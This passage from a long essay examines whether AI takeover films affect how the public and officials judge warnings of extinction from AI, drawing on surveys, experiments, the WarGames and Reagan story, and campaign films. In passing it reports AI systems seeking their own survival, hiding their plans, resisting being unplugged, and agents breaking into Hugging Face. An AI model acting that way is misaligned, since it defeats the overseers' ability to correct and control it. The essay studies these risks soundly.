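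The opposite inference, from a film to a forecast, fails for the same reason. Yudkowsky calls it generalising from fictional evidence. Joan, the pharmacist, should keep her estimate at 10 percent whether a friend mentions Skynet to frighten her or to reassure her.

Green's joke suggests a better argument, that the people who worry about AI got the idea from films. If they did, that would be a reason to give their opinions less weight. But Eden notes that the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that would design ever more intelligent machines in 1965, three years before *2001* and 19 before *The Terminator*. Fiction could still have influenced him, since stories about rebellious creations are much older than that.

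Even if every researcher's fear of AI came from a film, their arguments could still be sound. Whether Hinton is right that a system with goals will try to survive doesn't depend on which films he has seen. A critic has to find the faulty step in the argument. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, at least takes the right approach by examining separately the claims that AI will rapidly improve itself, that it will become superintelligent, and that its goals will be lethal to us.

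Resemblance to a film would also be a reason to doubt a warning that shared the film's unlikely details, such as time-travelling assassins. But the warning about AI and *The Terminator* share only an outline, which skluug reduces to the claims that people may build machines more powerful than themselves and that those machines may not share their goals. skluug thinks writers keep using this plot because both claims are plausible. That may be part of the reason, but writers also keep using implausible plots, such as zombie outbreaks.

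Suppose, though, that likeness to a film did make a disaster less likely. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure on one space shuttle launch in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. If Joan decided that the resemblance made extinction ten times less likely, her estimate would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, the same as the engineers' estimate for a shuttle failure. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. For Joan's estimate to fall that low, the resemblance would have to make extinction a million times less likely.

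One objection is that anyone could then demand our attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny. This reply works only if the estimates are at least somewhat reliable, and LeCun, for one, calls them wild guesses.

### The reasons people give

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed and why. About 31 percent disagreed. The organization's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons, with some people giving more than one.

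| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI will bring benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people, less than 1 percent of those surveyed, mentioned science fiction. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". If likeness to a film were a major reason for rejecting the warning, more people would probably have mentioned it.

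This doesn't rule out a larger influence. People don't always know why they find something far-fetched, and some of those who simply denied that AI would cause extinction may have had Skynet in mind. The statement was also a single sober sentence, with no picture of a robot above it. Many of those who said AI was not yet a threat may have thought the danger lay in the distant future, as the students in Budapest did.

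Films might also have influenced some of the other answers. One person thought AI would have no reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion. Another could not see how it would manage without a body. Neither dismissed the warning as fiction. They seem to have assumed, as many films do, that a dangerous machine needs feelings and a body, and then noticed that real AI has neither. If they learned this from films, the films made them less worried by teaching them something false about what makes a machine dangerous. But few people gave these reasons, and they could have picked up the assumption elsewhere.

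### Rejecting one scenario and dismissing the rest

Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that many people dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control. He considers this a mistake because the basic danger is the power that superintelligent machines would provide, whether people or the machines themselves used it. In his main example, an AI obeys a member of a doomsday cult who asks it to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola.

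Nielsen chose a cult because one has tried something similar. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with more than 10,000 recruits, killed dozens of people, carried out attacks with sarin gas, and tried to use biological weapons. He worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

Suppose that 6 of Joan's 10 percentage points are for a machine that escapes control, like Skynet, and 4 are for people, such as a cult, who use AI to kill everyone. If she became certain that no machine could escape control, her estimate should fall to about 4 percent, not zero, because people could still use AI to kill everyone.

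Films could encourage this mistake, since nearly all the famous ones are about a machine that turns on people. Someone who knows the danger only from these films has just one scenario to reject. But Nielsen doesn't blame films. He thinks people are used to technology that humans ultimately control and find it hard to believe that this could change. He has no survey showing how many people reason this way.

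In a footnote, Nielsen suggests that people are especially likely to dismiss the risk when they hear about the paperclip machine, and he gives the psychologist Steven Pinker as an example. People find the machine absurd even though it has no malice, guns or red eyes, which makes it harder to blame the Terminator for their dismissal. Nielsen adds that others are reminded of earlier scares that came to little, such as the Y2K computer bug, or don't want to think about death on that scale.

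Campaigners who have studied the problem give similar explanations. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concede that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and a story that doesn't relate to their own lives. Many readers also thought Hubinger's estimate was a blunder or marketing. All of these obstacles would remain even if articles never referred to the Terminator.

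### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether referring to a film makes a warning about AI less credible. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) came closest, testing hopeful and alarming texts and pictures. The alarming text warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and the menacing pictures showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films. Each participant read the alarming text, the hopeful text, both or neither, and saw menacing pictures, virtual assistants, friendly robots or no picture, which made 16 combinations. Support for AI was again measured on a scale from 0 to 4.

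Pictures of a Terminator seem to have strengthened the warning a little, rather than making people dismiss it. People who read the warning next to one were more opposed to AI than others who read it. They averaged 2.22, the lowest and so most opposed score of the 16 groups. Everyone who read only the warning averaged 2.41, so those who saw other pictures or none must have averaged about 2.5.

The result is weak evidence against the campaigners' complaint, because the effect was small and the pictures made no clear difference overall. Bingaman and colleagues also measured support for AI, not belief in the warning. A participant could have felt uneasy after seeing Skynet, reported less support for AI, and still thought extinction a silly idea. The warning was attributed only to an anonymous "some say", so the study couldn't test whether Terminator imagery damages a researcher's reputation.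 The experiment on autonomous weapons that Young and Carpenter describe in Good Authority found that the label "killer robots" made no significant difference, but it too measured support, in this case for a policy, rather than belief in a warning.

A direct test would be inexpensive. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks, as a check on whether one reading session can shift people's views. Researchers could put a picture of the Terminator on half of such packets, chosen at random, and ask readers how credible they found the articles and how likely they thought extinction was. Another version of the packet could begin with a statement denying any likeness to the film.

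That last version would help settle a dispute among campaigners. Many of them insist that the real danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. According to skluug, this is misleading and bad strategy. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, which is close to what many researchers fear. A listener who is told to forget the film, and then hears about machines that kill everyone, may suspect the speaker of hiding something.

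Distancing AI risk from *The Terminator* can also distort the warning. Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It drew on the researcher Paul Christiano's description of AI systems that seek influence, which Matthews took to mean influence over people through persuasion. Christiano later confirmed that this was a mistake, and that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. His scenario was more like the film than the article suggested. One misreading doesn't show that denying the likeness usually backfires, but campaigners should consider the possibility.

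### Whether doom distracts from present harms

Some critics object to talk of extinction even when nobody mentions a film. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price reports that they compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, which draws attention away from the real issues. They added that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation.

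Others make the same charge against fiction. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future. The academics thought that the dominant stories, including those in science fiction, were polarised between threats and miracle cures and distracted the public from what AI can do now. They are well placed to notice such confusion, but this was their impression, and Chubb and colleagues didn't measure whether the public was distracted.

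Price asks why people can't care about both extinction and present harms, since any sensible regulation would have to deal with both. He admits that time and money are limited, so a trade-off is possible. An experiment can test whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the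 style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
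| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both increases in the first row held up after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. So did February's increase for immediate harms, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. The only sign of distraction, May's drop of 0.42, narrowly failed the corrected test and may have been chance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold one would expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. The drop didn't recur in the larger June experiment, whose margin of error allows for a fall of only about 0.2 points.

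Whatever they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential catastrophe, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes does not seem to have been looking for support for warnings of existential catastrophe. On social media, she summarized the result as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance at that phrase but accepts the finding.

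The experiments rebut the charge that discussing long-term AI risks distracts individuals from present ones, at least in the short run and for people who take online surveys, but they don't settle whether it distracts institutions. A survey respondent can rate both dangers at 8 out of 10, but an editor with one page for AI or a legislator with time for one bill has to choose between them. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

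The results are also relevant to the complaint about films, because people who read plain headlines about catastrophe didn't dismiss them and came to think AI somewhat more capable of causing one. However, the question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" the outcome, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that people thought extinction was more likely.

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines rather than films. A film holds people's attention for two hours, so it could crowd out other worries even if five headlines don't. The closest evidence, from Norwich, suggests that it doesn't, since *The Day After Tomorrow* left filmgoers more concerned about other environmental dangers as well.

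## How officials and campaigners have used fiction

A film can matter without changing national opinion if it reaches one person with the power to act. *The Day After* left Ronald Reagan depressed, though it is hard to show that it changed what he did. Two other cases look stronger at first because, in each, a president watched a film about a dangerous computer and later signed an order on a related subject. Campaigners have also made their own films, hoping to have this kind of influence.

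### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), teenager David Lightman (Matthew Broderick) has his computer dial telephone numbers until another computer answers. He finds what he thinks are a company's unreleased games and picks one about nuclear war, but he has reached a military computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war and tries to launch the missiles it controls. Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it calls off the attack.

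The screenwriters of *WarGames*, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, took advice from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned the Defense Department about break-ins for years. Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that Ware dismissed the official claim that outsiders could not reach NORAD's computers. Ware said staff often left a way in so they could work from home at the weekend. Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the president to see the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

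Four days later, Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said "the problem is much worse than you think". The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose book *Dark Territory* is the main source for this story, writes that the question set off a string of memos, working groups and studies. They ended in September 1984 with a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

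The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that outsiders could easily intercept government communications and break into government computers. It created a committee to write security policy and gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) broad authority over standards. Some members of Congress did not want a spy agency overseeing civilian computers, and Congress later passed a bill removing much of this authority.

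New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. A 2023 Associated Press list of AI films, which WTOP carried, credits Reagan's questions about the film with leading to early safeguards for government computers. Official documents from the time support part of this story.

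| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1977 | President Carter's administration adopts a policy on protecting telecommunications, PD-24 |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan questions Vessey |
| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets for the first time to rewrite PD-24 |
| 6 September 1983 | The group receives a draft that also covers computers |
| April 1984 | A House subcommittee reports on computer security |
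| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

According to a covering note on the CIA's copy of the draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened the group to revise the 1977 policy. The official who wrote the note thought that including computers changed the policy's scope significantly, and said that the NSA's new role was controversial. Another government paper, *Comparison of Proposed NSDO with PD-24*, compares the proposed directive with the old policy and raises questions about privacy.

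The dates fit both Kaplan's account and an ordinary revision of a six-year-old policy. The group first met 12 weeks after Reagan saw the film, and it added the subject he had asked about. But NSDD-145 says it covers computers because the distinction between computers and telecommunications had begun to disappear, and anyone rewriting the policy in 1983 would have had to deal with that. Congress was also taking an interest independently of the president. The subcommittee report, which GAO, Congress's auditor, cites in later testimony, came out five months before the directive. Neither the draft nor the directive mentions *WarGames*, but this is weak evidence against the film's influence, because officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a national security document.

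Most likely, the film prompted a question that sped up or widened work the government would have had to do anyway. Vessey got his answer within a week because people in the Pentagon already knew it, and Ware had been trying for years to get them to act on what they knew. Reagan's interest gave the problem a higher priority, which is the step that premise 4 of the argument about AI films requires. He also used the film sensibly, asking a general to find out whether someone could break into NORAD rather than treating the film as evidence that they could.

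People remember the films that came before a policy and forget the rest, which is one reason for caution about crediting a film with a policy. The Reagans showed films to their staff at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights throughout the presidency. With that many films, a few were bound to come shortly before a decision on a similar subject. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the *WarGames* screening, told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films to be entertained and that they did not shape his policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. Weinberg accepts that *WarGames* stayed on Reagan's mind, and his denial doesn't cover computer security.

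Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says that congressional committees also watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1986. Legislators may have shown the clips to illustrate bills they already supported, but whoever chose them evidently thought they would help make the case.

*WarGames* is the best-known case of a film about a dangerous AI changing policy, but the change concerned hackers, and nobody seems to have acted on the part of the film about AI. Lightman only gets into the computer. The world nearly ends because the Air Force has given control of the missiles to a machine that does not understand what it is doing. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the screenwriters that he liked their message about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who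 was one of the models for Lightman, claims that the government did put more people in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he offers no evidence, and the published text of NSDD-145 contains nothing on the subject.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. He had earlier spent an evening at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film's opening minutes, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, quote Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

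Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned, and the rest of the article explains why. His science advisers had devoted two meetings to AI, and his Cabinet had discussed it at two more. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In June 2023, a month before the film opened, he met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. The White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from the big AI companies, and the order built on these.

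Boak and O'Brien write that the fake images and voices Biden had encountered led him to make labelling AI-generated content a priority in the order. They mention the film as something he watched to relax, and don't connect it to any part of the order.

News reports soon exaggerated the film's influence. Two days after the signing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, went further and presented the film as the start of his interest. Both relied on Reed's remark, which supports neither claim. The remark is evidence only that the film somewhat increased Biden's worry about a subject he had already been working on for months.

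The evidence that the film influenced Biden's order is much weaker than the evidence that *WarGames* influenced Reagan. Reagan asked his generals about something they had not been telling him. There is no report that Biden asked for anything after the film or changed the order. If an earlier draft lacked a provision that a later one included, that would be a reason to reconsider, but nobody has produced such drafts.

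### Generals and the Terminator

American defence officials have used fiction to make arguments. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill, and what adversaries would do with such machines. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and these turned out to make faster decisions, even if they were bad ones.

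Reynolds (2023), who collected these remarks for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that the Terminator image can become a reason to build autonomous weapons sooner, since few people would want to fight a war in which only the other side had Terminators. Cameron offers his film as a warning against this kind of arms race, but Work, in his question, comes close to using it as an argument for joining one. Reynolds also thinks the image hides the duller ways armies already use AI, such as sorting data to help choose targets.

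John Shanahan, an Air Force general, had a complaint much like that of the Future of Life Institute, but he wanted legislators to take AI seriously so that the armed forces would adopt it. He told Congress that nobody would believe in military AI until they had seen it work, and that people had to accept that it was "real and not just science fiction". If likeness to fiction makes AI easier to dismiss, it may hinder people who want to promote AI as well as people who want to warn about it.

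These remarks show that officials expect their listeners to know the films (premise 2), but not that the officials got their opinions from them. Work could have been just as worried about Chinese and Russian weapons if there had been no famous robot to mention.

### Films made as warnings

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls what happened in 1983 the "WarGames effect", in which an expert helps to make a frightening film and the film brings attention or money to the problem. Kirby told MEL Magazine that such a film works like the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, because it shows people a terrible future and makes clear that they can prevent it.

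The scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) wanted to reduce the "giggle factor", the public's tendency to laugh at the idea of a rock from space destroying civilisation. Kirby thinks the films led people to take the danger more seriously. But astronomers had watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, which had already given people a good reason to do so. Campaigners on AI risk say that films have made people take their concerns less seriously. Asteroid films show roughly the danger that astronomers have in mind, whereas AI films tend to add a machine that is conscious or hates people.

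The Future of Life Institute tried to raise public concern about autonomous weapons with *Slaughterbots*, a film of under eight minutes made with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They released it in November 2017, when governments were meeting in Geneva to discuss such weapons. In the film, a company boss shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand, recognises faces and carries enough explosive to kill one person. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology already exists in separate pieces and asks them to help prevent such weapons.

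The institute followed its own advice about the Terminator by giving the film's drones no feelings, plan or interest in humanity, and by having people choose the victims. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes on military technology, still found the film misleading because it assumes that governments would mass-produce these drones and let terrorists get hold of them, and that nobody would develop a defence. Russell and his colleagues published a reply, so the film at least started an argument among experts.

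Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots* online, but view counts don't measure persuasion. The Geneva talks went on for years without producing a ban, though this doesn't show that the film failed, because the states that opposed a ban had military reasons that no short film was likely to remove. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether the film changes viewers' opinions. The survey experiment in which neither the phrase "killer robots" nor questions about films changed American public opinion is a reason to expect little effect, though a film of a massacre is much stronger than a phrase.

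Charli Carpenter, one of the political scientists behind that experiment, had earlier studied the campaigners themselves. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons and observed the campaign's main events, because scholars often claimed that popular culture affects world politics but rarely checked. Campaigners did draw on films in public. In 2014, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published one article headed "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another on science fiction becoming reality. Interviews like Carpenter's are a good way to learn how campaigners use fiction and what they hope to gain from it, but they can't show whether a diplomat who heard a comparison to a film voted differently. That would require interviews with diplomats or, better still, a record of their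 positions before and after they heard it.

*Writing Doom* (2024), Suzy Shepherd's short film about extinction, won the grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest for creative works explaining the risks of superintelligence. In the film, the writers of a television series have to make a superintelligent AI their next villain, and a newcomer who has studied machine learning keeps telling them why their ideas won't work. The newcomer explains that the machine doesn't need to be evil, that it would not reveal its plans, and that the heroes could not simply unplug it. Like the makers of the Entity, the writers have the problem that a realistic version of the machine would win. Shepherd avoids this problem by showing the writers' discussion instead of the catastrophe. People who already worry about AI have praised the film, but their praise doesn't show whether it persuades anyone else,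 and no published study seems to have tested that.

Some people who worry about AI have proposed a larger effort to produce realistic stories of AI catastrophe for a mass audience. They hope the stories would frighten people about the right things and so win support for safety research and regulation. But very few films become hits, and having to stay realistic makes a hit less likely. Audiences might enjoy the story without believing it, as most presumably did with *The Terminator*. Even viewers who were persuaded might do nothing that reduces the risk. One person who proposed such an effort thought it very unlikely to justify its cost, but saw a small chance of a great success.

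*Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* cost $20 million and, on the generous assumptions used earlier, changed about 100,000 minds. That is roughly $200 each, before subtracting what the film earned. A film with the same budget that sold 50 million tickets would change minds for about $4 each. The case for funding such a film therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of a hit, which nobody can predict from a script.

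Another objection to using fiction is that news of real accidents would raise more concern about AI, so anyone who wants the public to worry could wait for one to happen. This was speculation when people first raised it, but focus groups in 2026 gave it some support.

### How plain warnings compare

Whether a film is worth making also depends on what an ordinary article or talk can do. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has run two rounds of surveys on news stories about AI. The first group received an article or video in December 2022, and the second in April 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, asked people to compare short messages about different dangers from AI. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious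 reports on focus groups whose members turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk.

| Test | People | Main result | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory, first round | 500 Americans and Dutch people | Average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | None |
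| Observatory, second round | 350 Americans | Average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the article or video | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Messages about extinction came last of six themes | Not needed for a ranking |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal men and women, number not given | A real incident persuaded people more than warnings from company heads | None |
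| Kestin and Soares | 89 of about 180 people at the talk | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | None |

The first round of the Observatory's surveys and the Harvard event produced similar increases, of between 6 and 7 points. That would be an impressive result for a film, but without a control group, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the message. Suppose Joan, the pharmacist, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, reads an article on AI and then says 17. She may have found the article convincing, guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or thought about the subject properly for the first time because they asked. If a second group had read about gardening and moved from 10 to 13, we could attribute only 4 of Joan's 7 points to the article.

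The Observatory had enough participants to include a control group. Detecting a rise of 7 points takes about 130 people in each group, by the rule of thumb used earlier for an experiment with films, and the Observatory had 500 in its first round alone.

For its other main measure, the Observatory asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction, and counted someone as more aware if AI appeared or moved up the list after the article. By this measure, awareness rose in 40 percent of the first group. The method is also flawed, because the Observatory counted people who moved AI down as showing no effect instead of subtracting them from the total. If 15 out of 100 people moved AI up for no particular reason and 15 moved it down, the success rate would be 15 percent for an article that had no effect.

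In the second round, an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* calling for AI development to be shut down raised estimates most, by about 11 points. An essay in the same magazine by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, was one of the two items that raised them least, by about 4 points. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people better, but only 50 people saw each item. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between two items would be about 6 points, so most of the ranking could be chance. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One reader pointed out that Prolific's American users are unusually educated and liberal. Neither round included a later survey to see whether the change lasted.

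The Harvard event has a more serious problem with its audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there one evening in March about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent. The Harvard attendees were also asked to assume that AI companies would carry on mostly unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

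The median rose 20 points, to 70 percent, after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to Soares, and questions from the audience. People were choosing between seven ranges, so this rise was a move from one range to the next. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may be easier to persuade because experts have already heard the arguments. But these groups are tiny, and the results leave out the 40 people who answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results make the talk look more persuasive than it was.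 Soares and Kestin, who wrote the study, were also the two people on stage. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and also that people may have felt pressure to give a higher number.

Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent at Harvard. The wording comes from a statement that leading scientists signed in 2023. Agreeing with it doesn't require giving anything up, so someone could agree and still rank AI ninth out of ten problems, as Joan does.

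Trippenbach and colleagues showed each participant 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The extinction messages did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

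This ranking is useful to a campaigner who can buy only one advertisement, but it isn't evidence that warnings of extinction fail, because something has to come last even if every message works. The test also didn't measure whether any message changed a belief or led anyone to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording matters a good deal. One badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to lower the whole mental health theme's ranking, and better wording might have raised extinction's. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start from everyday harms, and their results fit that advice, but they tested the appeal of the messages, not the campaign itself.

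Engagious held its first focus groups on 28 and 29 July 2026. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that a danger people had considered speculative now seemed real to them.

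Of the five tests, this one bears most directly on fiction. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants themselves named *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and other titles in response, but they did not dismiss the warning. This is roughly what skluug, who advised campaigners to stop denying the likeness, would have predicted.

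But Engagious gives no sample size and does not say who paid for the research. It also changed several things between the rounds, including the executives, the incident, the mention of Hollywood and an argument about AI making people dumber, so the improvement could have come from any of them. A third round could test the effect of mentioning Hollywood by telling everyone about Hugging Face but mentioning Hollywood to only a random half.

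## Whether public concern has followed the films or the events

In the August 2026 focus groups, the story of the Hugging Face break-in persuaded participants more than warnings from company heads did. If real events matter that much, national polls should show concern rising after them, regardless of which films are showing. Checking this requires polls that repeat the same question for years. Our World in Data notes that such data on attitudes to AI is rare because most surveys capture a single moment.

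### How many people already knew the films

Most Americans had seen a film about AI well before the recent alarm. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. Forty percent said they learned about AI from films or television shows. Only social media (45 percent) and television reports (42 percent) were more common sources, and 13 percent mentioned using products with AI in them. The share who rely on films may well be lower now, since the students in Budapest drew less on science fiction once they had used AI themselves. Films may also have given some people a favorable view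 of robots.

A few people in the 2019 survey did connect films with disaster. One Australian wrote that AI could be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)", and an American asked whether anybody else watched science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". But 35 years after *The Terminator* came out, only 17 percent of Americans who had heard of AI expected it to be mostly bad for society in the long term, while 21 percent expected it to be mostly good and 40 percent thought it depended on what happened. The question did not mention extinction, so a person could have expected AI to be mostly good and still seen a small chance of catastrophe.

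### Worry about extinction since 2023

The best repeated question comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". When YouGov (2023) first asked it, on 3 April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned. Critics objected that an earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed respondents.

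YouGov asked again a few days later, in a poll of 1,000 adult citizens. This time it saved the alarming phrase for later in the poll, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. The total was again 46 percent. The order of the questions seems to have mattered little, which is weak evidence against a large priming effect.

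The table sets the later surveys beside real events and films about an AI takeover.

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Recent events | Recent takeover film |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (two surveys) | 46% | ChatGPT (November 2022), open letter calling for a pause in AI development (March 2023) | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | Scientists' statement on extinction (May 2023) | *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (July 2023) |
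| November–December 2024 | 36% | – | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | – | *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (May 2025) |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Attack on Hugging Face (July 2026), developers' warnings (September 2026) | *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (February 2026) |

The series starts four months after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raised worry, but it does show that worry can fall. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question to 1,989 adults that November, the total had fallen 3 points, and MarketingProfs reports that it was 36 percent among 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. Neither the scientists' statement nor *Dead Reckoning* prevented the decline. The statement may have raised worry for a few weeks in the summer of 2023, when nobody was repeating the question, but any effect had gone by November.

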